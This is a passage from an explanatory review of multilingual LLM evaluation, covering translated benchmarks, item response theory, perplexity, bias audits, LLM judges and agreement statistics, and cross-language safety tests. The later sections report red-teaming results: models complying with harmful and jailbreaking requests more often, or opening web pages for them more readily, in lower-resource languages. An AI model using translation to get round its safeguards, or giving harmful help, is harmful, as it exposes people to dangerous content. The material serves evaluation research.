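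Turkish and Telugu are among the Global MMLU languages whose machine translations volunteers edited. The volunteers changed an average of 362 of the 14,042 questions per language, under 3%, so most of the Telugu text is unedited machine translation. Singh and colleagues warn that the number of edits reflects how much time people had, not the quality of the translation. Yukhymenko and colleagues found grammatical mismatches between questions and answers in the Ukrainian version, which volunteers also edited.

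An average over many languages can also hide large differences between them. On the questions without special cultural content, the standard deviation of a model's scores was 3.2 points across high-resource languages (those with plenty of text) and 6.4 points across low-resource ones. Singh and colleagues took these groups from an earlier classification that places Hindi and Turkish in the high-resource group, Korean in the middle, and Telugu and Swahili in the low-resource group.

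### Agreement with human judgment

If translation damages a benchmark, its ranking of models may no longer match users' opinions of them. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with non-English benchmarks. About 61% of the benchmarks used text originally written in the language, and 13% used human translations. The researchers also tested 30 models on eight common benchmarks in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

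The Spearman correlation with the human rankings was 0.74 to 0.82 for ARC and 0.71 to 0.86 for MGSM, the mathematics benchmark, but only 0.30 to 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU. It was lowest, at 0.11 to 0.30, for XQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage. Wu and colleagues suggest that translation errors do less harm to science and mathematics questions because reasoning depends less on language.

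Wu and colleagues' best-known comparison is in Chinese. CMMLU, a collection of real Chinese exam questions, correlated with human judgment at 0.682, while two translated versions of MMLU correlated at 0.473 and 0.487. Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks are crucial, but this evidence covers only one local benchmark in one language. The CMMLU correlation is also imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.84 based on 30 models. CMMLU's questions differ from MMLU's in content as well as wording, and the comparison has no English baseline to show how well the original MMLU correlates with human judgment.

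Other figures in the same table weaken the conclusion. Translated ARC correlated with human rankings at 0.818 in Chinese, higher than the local exam. Translated HellaSwag correlated at 0.68 to 0.81 in the four European languages, far above MMLU, although Thellmann and colleagues found many more errors in their version of HellaSwag. For ranking models, what a benchmark tests may therefore matter more than how well it is translated.

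Replacing the machine-translated MMLU with Global MMLU, a better translation, raised the correlation by only 0.004 to 0.028. The largest gain was in Russian, where volunteers had edited only part of a machine translation. Wu and colleagues' description of Global MMLU as a human translation is therefore inaccurate for Russian. They also say Google Translate produced the machine-translated versions, while Singh and colleagues and Thellmann and colleagues say ChatGPT did.

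Human votes are also an imperfect standard. In the same review, writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of users' requests to chatbots. A model can write badly but know a lot of chemistry, so a low correlation with votes doesn't prove that a knowledge test is invalid.

### How item response theory describes a question

A benchmark score treats all questions alike. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates separate properties for each question from the answers of many test-takers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

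P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If b = 0 and a = 1, a model with an ability of −1 succeeds 27% of the time and one with an ability of 1 succeeds 73%. If a = 2, these chances become 12% and 88%.

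A one-parameter version gives every question the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that even a very weak model answers correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c might be around 0.25.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The formula therefore can't separate a weaker model from a harder test any better than the raw score can.

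Researchers can still find individual questions that change more than the rest. In a translated test, differential item functioning means that a question is harder in one language version than in another after accounting for differences in overall ability. Here is an invented example with four questions and a = 1:

| Question | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Telugu | Change | Change beyond the common 0.5 |
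|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

An evaluator uses questions A, B and C as anchors, assuming that their change of 0.5 reflects Telugu as a whole, and subtracts it. Question D is still 1.5 harder after this adjustment. A model with a 50% chance on each of B and D in English would then have a 50% chance on B in Telugu but only 18% on D. These statistics don't show the cause, so a person has to find it. The translator may have chosen the wrong technical term, or the question may involve something unfamiliar to Telugu writers.

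### Which properties survive translation

Dhar and colleagues estimated these properties separately for each language version of two benchmarks, MGSM and a set of 400 Global MMLU questions in English, German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

The table adds results for guessing and for Global MMLU to the MGSM results from the first section. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, and its expected value for unrelated rankings is 1 divided by the number of versions, about 0.09 for MGSM and 0.14 for Global MMLU. The Global MMLU figures are ranges because Dhar and colleagues analysed six subject groups separately.

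| Property | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, two-parameter version | 0.526 | 0.421 to 0.642 |
| Discrimination, two-parameter version | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319 |
| Guessing, three-parameter version | 0.408 | 0.365 to 0.547 |

In the worst subject group of Global MMLU, estimates of item discrimination agree across languages no better than chance. Imprecise estimates could cause this, so Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and repeated the analysis on each. Within a language, the estimates from the two halves agreed well. The guessing figure for MGSM is hard to interpret because the benchmark's answers are numbers, which a model can rarely guess.

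Agreement also depended on the languages and subjects. With the one-parameter version, the difficulty rankings for MGSM correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. In Global MMLU, agreement was higher for science and medical questions (average W of 0.65) than for other subjects (0.56). This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that science questions rarely depend on local knowledge.

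Dhar and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions they tested changed in difficulty by a statistically significant amount. The share was highest in Telugu and Swahili, at 63% each. For Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, and the figure for Swahili was 69%. Among questions with significant changes, the typical shift was large enough to change a model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points.

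These percentages count questions that look harder or easier after translation, whatever the reason, so they are not rates of mistranslation. A scoring program that misreads French numbers, like the one Peter and colleagues found, would make questions with answers above 999 look harder in French. A question about an American holiday might become harder in Swahili even if the translation is faultless.

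Model rankings carry over between languages better than the properties of individual questions do. Developers sometimes save money by testing models on only the most informative half of a benchmark. Dhar and colleagues chose that half by question difficulty in one language and used it to rank models in another. For models not used in the selection, the typical correlation with the full ranking was 0.949 for MGSM and 0.877 for Global MMLU. When they also considered how well each question separates stronger from weaker models and how easily it can be guessed, the Global MMLU figure fell to 0.729, while the MGSM figure hardly changed.

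Even the better result doesn't show that the method is necessary, because a much simpler rule, choosing questions by their average accuracy across models, gave 0.954 and 0.879. A shortened test based on difficulty can still rank models reasonably well in another language, but the most informative questions in English may not be the most informative in Swahili.

### Why probability scores change units

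Some benchmarks, like the pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in the previous section, compare the probabilities a model assigns to several given texts. The model assigns a probability to each token, a piece of text produced by the tokeniser, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Because the product is tiny, researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The negative of this sum is measured in nats, so a sentence with a probability of e^(−30) has a total of 30 nats.

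Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, averages this total over the tokens:

perplexity = e^(total nats / number of tokens)

Perplexity can make a model look better than it is in languages with high tokeniser fertility (many tokens per word), which are often the ones it handles worst. Lower perplexity normally indicates better prediction, but it also depends on the number of tokens. If a model assigns two sentences the same total negative log-likelihood of 30 nats, it gives them equal probability. Yet a sentence split into 10 tokens has a perplexity of e^3, or about 20, while one split into 30 tokens has a perplexity of e^1, or about 2.7.

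Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, removes the tokeniser from the denominator. The two sentences would then have the same score if they took up the same number of bytes, but in the usual encoding an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter or vowel sign takes three. If an English sentence has 40 bytes, its Hindi translation has 100, and both have a total of 30 nats, the scores are 0.75 and 0.30 nats per byte, so Hindi again looks easier for no linguistic reason.

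Comparing the totals for whole translated sentences avoids both denominators. This works best when the sentences express the same content, but even then one translation may be wordier, more formal or more predictable than another. Totals also favour short texts, because each additional token usually lowers the probability. This can distort multiple-choice tests, where the correct option may be the shortest in English and the longest in Finnish. None of these methods corrects for a tokeniser that splits text into fragments that are hard for the model to learn from.

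Averaging causes another problem when two options differ in only one word. Suppose a model prefers that word in one option by 2 nats, and a score compares the two options like this:

score = e^(L₁) / (e^(L₁) + e^(L₂))

L₁ and L₂ are the average log-probabilities per token. In a text of 5 tokens, a total difference of 2 becomes 0.4 and the score is 0.60. In a text of 20 tokens, it becomes 0.1 and the score is 0.52, close to the neutral value of 0.5. Using total log-probabilities instead would give a score of 0.88 for both texts. Averaging therefore makes the same preference for a word look weaker in the longer text.

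### Lower bias scores in translation

Kumar used this averaged score in the social bias audit described in the first section. Each of the 362 English items has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and a score above 0.5 means the model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability. Two hundred items came from StereoSet, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and 125 came from BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions about members of two groups. Kumar wrote the other 37.

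The ten models averaged 0.536 in English. Every model scored lower on average in all seven other languages, down to 0.505 in Swahili. The change is larger in a simple count, with the models favoring the stereotyped continuation on 63% of the English items but only 51% of the Swahili ones. An auditor might conclude that the models are almost free of bias in Swahili.

Kumar tested each of the 70 combinations of model and language, and 28 had a drop too large to attribute to chance. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English, the baseline from the first section, showed such a drop. Because all the models read the same translations, the 70 results are not independent, so Kumar also averaged over models and compared item by item. In that analysis, the drop was clearly larger for Hindi, Korean and Swahili than for reworded English. The evidence was marginal for Arabic, Chinese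 and French, and Spanish again showed no detectable drop. StereoSet items accounted for most of the decrease.

A real drop in the average still doesn't show that a model is fairer. Suppose two items score 0.7 and 0.6 in English and 0.2 and 0.8 in Swahili. The average falls from 0.65 to a neutral 0.5, although both Swahili scores are further from neutral than the English ones. Kumar found a less extreme version of this pattern. In most languages, scores were about as far from 0.5 as in English, but an item's English score predicted its translated score poorly (the correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.48 between original and reworded English). Hindi scores looked closer to neutral because they were averaged over longer continuations. With totals, they were slightly further from neutral than English scores.

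Unreliable scores in the other languages could also weaken the correlation. To check this, Kumar had a language model reword some of the Hindi and Spanish items in the same language. Original and reworded scores correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish, so the scores are not just noise. But rewording changes the items less than translation does. The rewordings kept the words that distinguish the two continuations, and 41% of the text fields didn't change.

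Translation errors explain only a little of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the continuations. The failures included translating the name "Ebony" as the wood and mixing levels of politeness within some Korean pairs. The drop relative to reworded English was 0.020 on all translations and 0.018 on those that fully preserved the contrast. On the latter, the correlation with English scores rose only to 0.27. No native speakers checked these judgments, so subtler changes in meaning may remain.

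Mistakes in the scoring software can hide such results. In one published release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotyped option, which is easy to mistake for the stereotyped one, and BBQ's answers are easy to assign to the wrong groups. When Kumar deliberately introduced both errors, the English average fell to 0.49 and every reliable drop disappeared. The software gave no warning, and the false result looked like convincing evidence that the models behave the same in every language.

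Two explanations for the lower scores remain. The models may have learned different associations in each language, or translation may change what an item expresses even when its words are accurate. Kumar's data can't distinguish between them, because every model read the same translation. Items written by native speakers would help, but they would also change the test. Kumar notes that KoBBQ, a Korean version of BBQ, found that many of the original items do not work in Korean as written.

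## Automated graders in languages other than English

Software can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key. A summary or a reply to a dangerous request has no single correct wording, so developers often use an automated grader (also called an LLM judge), which is a language model that scores another model's answers. If the grader is worse at Telugu than at English, a Telugu score reflects the grader's mistakes as well as those of the model under test. A lenient grader can raise a model's score, whereas broken questions usually lower it.

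### How a grader works and how researchers check it

A grader receives a rubric (the criteria for judging), a question and an answer, and returns a verdict. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) used a typical prompt for reading comprehension, instructing the grader to judge whether the answer was correct according to a given passage, ignore the answer's length, and return "correct" or "incorrect" with a sentence or two of justification. The instructions were in English and named the language of the answer. Other graders give a score from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two answers.

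To validate a grader, researchers ask people to judge a sample of the same answers by the same rubric, ideally without seeing the grader's verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which both reach the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is rare. Suppose a person and a grader each mark 6 of 100 answers as unsafe, but only one answer is on both lists:

| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
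|---|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Person: safe | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the answers, although the grader missed five of the six that the person considered unsafe. A grader that called everything safe would reach 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

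If both raters gave their verdicts at random, each choosing one verdict 6% of the time and the other 94%, they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872 of the answers. Their actual agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests partly translated into Chinese or Spanish. Of 2,691 answers from GPT-5.4-mini, one grader marked 5 as unsafe and another marked 19. Only one answer was marked unsafe by both. The graders agreed on 99.2% of the answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.08.

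Neither raw agreement nor a chance-corrected measure such as kappa is enough on its own. A low kappa doesn't prove that a grader is bad, because a sample with almost no unsafe answers is a poor test of whether it can recognise them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six graders on the same answers in English and in five machine translations, including Telugu and Hindi. On questions about matters such as financial advice, the grader Command-A's verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal matched across languages 99.89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.00 because almost none of the answers were refusals. On questions about violence and similar harms, which models often refuse, raw agreement was lower, at 96%, but alpha was 0.91.

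Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each answer, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If 10 of 11 raters say "correct", 45 of the 55 pairs agree, or 82%. The average of these shares over all answers is the observed agreement in the formula, and the chance agreement comes from the pooled verdicts of all raters.

### Consistency between languages is not accuracy

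Fu and Liu tested five graders on five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. The graders judged only each dataset's reference answers, in parallel versions, and Fu and Liu treated each language version as a separate rater. They report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, with lower consistency in low-resource languages. This measures whether a grader gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages, not whether it agrees with people, because the calculation includes no human verdicts. The paper's detailed results average lower than 0.3, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

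Fleiss' kappa is poorly suited to a test in which nearly every answer is correct. On XQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reference answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o accepted 92.0% and had a kappa of 0.37. By the kappa formula, these figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave two language versions of an answer the same verdict about 96% of the time, and GPT-4o about 91%. GPT-3.5 was therefore more accurate and more consistent in raw terms, despite its lower kappa. A perfect grader would accept every answer, and its kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, graded mostly reference answers in 27 languages and also attribute their near-zero Fleiss' kappa to the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers.

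The share of reference answers that a grader rejects is more informative. On the mathematics problems of MGSM, it ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 44% for Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. Faulty benchmark questions can explain only part of that. The figures pool all languages, so they don't show how much worse the graders were outside English. Other results do point to a language effect. Llama 3.3's verdicts on the Telugu and English versions of the mathematics answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.002, and it accepted only 64% of the mathematics answers overall, so a shortage of rejections can't explain the low kappa. But Fu and Liu give no cut-off for "low-resource" and apply the label to Arabic, which other researchers place among the languages with the most resources.

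Making a grader more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one modified grader's accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-ProX rose from 56.2% to 58.5%, while its agreement across languages (Fleiss' kappa) fell from 0.55 to 0.50.

### Graders that nobody checked in the target language

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used automated graders in multilingual work. In 23 of them, researchers compared the grader with people or with known correct labels in at least one language. In two others, they checked only whether the grader agreed with itself, and in the remaining eight they did not check it directly. Three of those eight papers used the grader on answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The review counts a language as low-resource if it falls in the lower four of six classes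 in a 2020 ranking of languages by available data.

Even among the 23 checked papers, some do not cover every language in which the grader was used. One team built a dialogue grader for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, because a rated English dataset already existed. Results in one language do not always hold in others. In a study by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, which the review summarises, GPT-4o was the most accurate grader in English, 6 to 8 points ahead of Qwen and Llama models, but Qwen was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in German, Spanish and French.

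The review's most detailed evidence on low-resource languages comes from Watts and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages. Kappa, which here measures agreement between GPT-4 and people, averaged 0.49 for choosing the better of two answers and 0.31 for scoring answers one at a time. Agreement on single answers was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. But rankings of models based on GPT-4's choices and on people's choices were fairly similar, with a Kendall correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean the same order). A grader may therefore be good enough to rank models in a language even if its individual judgments are unreliable.

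The review also cites a study by Hada and colleagues in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in languages with fewer resources or a non-Latin script. The study's nine languages were all European or East Asian, and none is low-resource by the review's definition. The study therefore doesn't test whether graders are even more lenient in Yoruba, though that is plausible.

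The review recommends validating a grader in every language where researchers use it. It advises researchers to have people evaluate at least a small sample, to describe those evaluators, and to report statistical uncertainty. It also recommends using a simpler automatic measure if it works as well, and checking a grader's cultural and specialist knowledge separately from its command of the language. These checks are hardest to carry out in the languages that need them most, because few qualified evaluators are available.

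### Prompts that help one grader and harm another

A grader's scores also depend on its instructions. Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four graders. In one comparison, translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the answer raised the average score given by Gemma 3 by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the average given by Aya Expanse by 0.32. For answers in Yoruba, Gemma's average rose by 0.76 and Aya's fell by 2.16.

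Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some languages, so a poor Yoruba prompt may explain part of Aya's drop. It wouldn't explain why Gemma's score rose with the same prompt, but much of that rise may be due to Gemma's low starting point. With the plain English prompt, Gemma gave unusually low scores, averaging only 2.29 for reference answers to questions.

Comparing graders' scores with human ratings of translations into 11 African languages provides a better test. With English instructions that told the grader not to penalise non-English text, the correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for Gemma and 0.33 for Aya. With translated instructions, Gemma's correlation rose to 0.46 and Aya's fell to 0.22. A prompt that improves one grader can therefore make another worse, so researchers need to validate the grader and its prompt together.

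### When errors differ by language

Whether grading errors spoil a comparison between languages depends on whether the error rates differ. Let *r* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the grader reports:

reported unsafe rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

If *s* and *f* are the same in both languages, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). Such errors blur the comparison but don't reverse it, provided that *s* is larger than *f*. Errors that differ by language can hide a gap or create one. In these invented examples, the grader always has *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 in English:

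| Grader's errors in Telugu | True rate, English | True rate, Telugu | Reported rate, English | Reported rate, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in English | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Misses more unsafe answers (*s* = 0.4) | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Flags more safe answers (*f* = 0.15) | 10% | 10% | 12.5% | 21.5% |

Grading more answers reduces chance variation, but in the last row it would only make the false gap look more certain. Reporting kappa for each language would not reveal the problem either, because kappa doesn't show whether a grader more often mislabels answers as "safe" or as "unsafe".

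In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, the graders' errors mostly cancelled out. Replacing one grader with another raised the unsafe rate for Gemini's answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part of a request changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The graders apparently had different standards for what counts as unsafe but applied them fairly evenly whether or not the harmful part was translated. However, Chinese and English both have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Telugu.

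### Translation, audits and corrected rates

One remedy is to translate answers into English before grading them. This helps only if the translator makes fewer damaging errors than the grader would make in the original language. Mehrabi and colleagues found that prompts asking the grader to translate first had the lowest average correlation with human scores, 0.32, compared with 0.48 for prompts telling the grader to act as an expert. The graded texts were translations and summaries, where fluency matters, and a grader can't judge the original's fluency from an English version. The finding may therefore not apply to safety grading, although *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that safety grading was also more accurate without translation in preliminary experiments.

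Another remedy is to have native speakers audit a sample. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages. The paper attributes many disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised the overall kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67. Government institutes have also compared graders with people in joint international tests.

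People can also disagree with each other. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators judged each sampled answer in their first or primary language, across 13 language settings. Their individual judgments matched the dataset's model-generated labels 72.6% of the time. The answers were deliberately borderline between safe and unsafe, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary answers. In such difficult cases, one native speaker's judgment is a weak standard for evaluating a grader.

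An audit can also be used to correct the reported rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

*r* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the second row of the table, the Telugu values give (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is the true rate. Using the English value of *s* would give 0.09 and hide the gap.

Zhou and colleagues' audit of 185 answers is too small to correct their main grader's unsafe rate precisely. The grader agreed closely with people on refusals (kappa 0.92) but less closely on unsafe answers (0.78). The published error counts and kappa imply that people judged 15 answers unsafe. The grader caught 14 of these and wrongly flagged 6 of the 170 safe ones, so the share of unsafe answers it catches (*s*) is about 93% and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags (*f*) is about 3.5%. If it flagged 10% of a larger set, the corrected rate would be about 7%. But with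 only six false flags, *f* could plausibly be between 1.5% and 7.5%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from about 9% down to about 3%.

These error rates also don't apply to every model. At an *f* of 3.5%, the grader should have wrongly flagged about 95 of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 answers, but it flagged only five. That model refused almost every harmful request, and a refusal contains little that a grader could mistake for harmful content. Error rates can also differ between languages that the grader understands equally well, because a model may refuse in English but give a vague answer in Telugu, which is easier to misgrade.

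Evaluators can make better use of a small audit by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately in each language. Suppose a grader flags 10% of Telugu answers, and native speakers judge 60% of the sampled flagged answers and 2% of the sampled unflagged ones to be unsafe. The estimated rate of unsafe answers is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%. The sample of unflagged answers still has to be large, because if 4% of them were unsafe instead of 2%, the estimate would rise to 9.6%.

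## Safety tests based on what a model answers or does

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how many of its answers are harmful. A person or an automated grader judges the answers, so grading errors affect these tests too. Even with perfect grading, a model can have a low harm rate because it misunderstands the requests, refuses them or answers them incompetently.

### Three ways to give a harmless answer

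The harm rate is therefore roughly a product of three factors:

harm rate = *u* × *c* × *k*

Here *u* is the share of requests the model understands, *c* is the share of those it complies with, and *k* is the share of the resulting answers that are competent enough to do harm. In this invented example, the last column shows the same model after further training that improves its command of the language but doesn't change its safeguards:

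| | English | Low-resource language | Same language after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands (*u*) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Complies (*c*) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Answers competently (*k*) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Harm rate | 8.9% | 8.8% | 28.3% |

The model complies three and a half times as often in the low-resource language, but the first two harm rates are almost equal because its poor command of the language hides its weak safeguards. When its command of the language improves, the harm rate triples.

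Counting refusals separately would show the difference. The model refuses 89% of the English requests (0.99 × 0.90) but only about 33% of those in the low-resource language (0.50 × 0.65). In that language, 59% of its answers are neither refusals nor harmful, compared with 2% in English.

### Failures that count as safe answers

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models that could open web pages. They used 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. They class the last four languages as lower-resource because mC4, a large collection of web text, contains little text in them. Each request came with an English page containing relevant material. The model first decided whether to open the page and then wrote an answer.

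In a separate test of understanding, they asked the models to summarise in English the goal of each request. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the lower-resource languages. The larger models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages.

The table compares the small models with four commercial ones whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are not public. Harm rates cover only cases where the model opened the page.

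| Models | Language of the request | Opened the page | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | English | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Small | Lower-resource | 92.1% | 52.7% |
| Commercial | English | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| Commercial | Lower-resource | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The small models gave harmful answers less often in the lower-resource languages than in English, but this came with less competence rather than more caution. An automated audit of the harmless answers suggests that the models refused about as often as in English, around 25% of the time, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0% of the total. Excluding refusals, about 89% of the English answers were harmful, compared with 71% in the lower-resource languages. The commercial models understood the requests better, and their harm rate rose in the lower-resource languages.

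The small models' harmless answers were mostly refusals in English (70.1%, with 23.8% failures) but mostly failures in Lao (71.2%, with 23.3% refusals). In another part of the experiment, the requests were in English but the models had to answer in the language of a translated page. Of 200 harmless answers that the small models gave in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% were refusals and 51.5% were unusable or declined because of the language. The second figure drops to 34.5% without vague, general answers, which a model might give on purpose to avoid helping. Among the larger models' harmless answers, refusals were the largest group in every language.

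The harm rate also depends on how often the model opens a page. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened it for 39.5% of the English requests and all of the Lao ones. After opening it, the model gave harmful answers 73.5% of the time in English and 48.5% in Lao. Multiplying the two rates gives a harmful outcome for about 29% of English requests and 49% of Lao ones, so a test that measured only the answers would wrongly rank English as the riskier language.

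To check whether models open pages more often in some languages whatever the request, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless requests for a summary. The commercial models opened the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. They opened it for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo, so they distinguished less well between harmful and harmless requests in Igbo.

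The three-factor formula does not fit these results perfectly. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the small models gave harmful answers 53.7% of the time when they failed to identify the goal of a request in a lower-resource language, and 71.0% of the time when they identified it. Poor comprehension therefore lowers the harm rate but is not a reliable safeguard. The page was in English, so a model could probably repeat harmful material from it without fully understanding the request.

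The evidence on page opening is stronger than the evidence on answers because software records each opening, so no grader has to interpret it. Translation errors also explain little of the increase. Counting only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest automated checks of meaning, the rise across all ten models was 23.3 points instead of 27.5. Native speakers checked the harm labels in English, Chinese and Hindi and agreed with the grader on 78% to 85% of answers. Nobody checked the labels in the lower-resource languages or the audit's division of harmless answers into refusals and failures.

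### The joint test in ten languages

Human judgment played a larger part in a joint exercise that several governments' AI institutes ran in 2025. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models with publicly available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but does not reveal which is "Model A" and which is "Model B".

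The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 attempts to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards (jailbreaking), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts in nine other languages, using human and machine translation with checks by native speakers. A third model and people fluent in each language graded the answers. The published safety results use the human judgments.

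On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The rate was slightly lower in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points. Answers to jailbreaking prompts were the least acceptable, and answers about intellectual property were the most acceptable in most languages.

The main findings differed by language. The middle column shows how often the grader disagreed with people.

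| Language | Disagreement | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaking prompts for at least one model |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Invented facts, incoherent text, and warnings followed by some harmful help |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Warnings followed by some harmful help |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Indirect refusals, with poorer explanations than in English |
| French | 8.3% | Indirect refusals |
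| Korean | 6.7% | Indirect refusals, and about 50% acceptable on jailbreaking prompts for at least one model |
| Swahili | 5% or less | The same low rate on jailbreaking prompts, and gaps of up to 31 points between the models |
| Malay | 5% or less | Answers that mixed in a similar language |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No clear difference from English on a smaller set of prompts |
| English | 5% or less | Lower acceptability than other languages on privacy |

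The Cantonese result covers only privacy and intellectual property, not jailbreaking, the category in which other languages did worst. Surprisingly, English was about 8 points behind the best other language on privacy for Model A and 14 points behind for Model B. Because there were only 148 privacy prompts and the best language was chosen from nine, chance could explain much of the 8-point gap, though probably not all of the 14-point one.

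Between English and other languages, over 80% of the differences in acceptability arose because the models answered differently, rather than because judges had different standards. But an answer had to be both safe and relevant to count as acceptable, so the score doesn't separate weak safeguards from weak language skills. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was a particular person's parent. The model replied with barely comprehensible Telugu about a film career, followed by a repeated English paragraph about an actress. This was neither a refusal nor a useful disclosure of private information. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for difficult cases during the exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend more labels for incoherent and irrelevant answers.

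Refusals also vary by language. Annotators noted that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. In Cantonese, some answers steered the user towards a legal alternative without refusing outright. A program that counted only phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss these indirect refusals.

The results come from one run per language. Beforehand, the institutes had repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and judged the results consistent enough. Few people annotated each language, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

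### The joint test of agents

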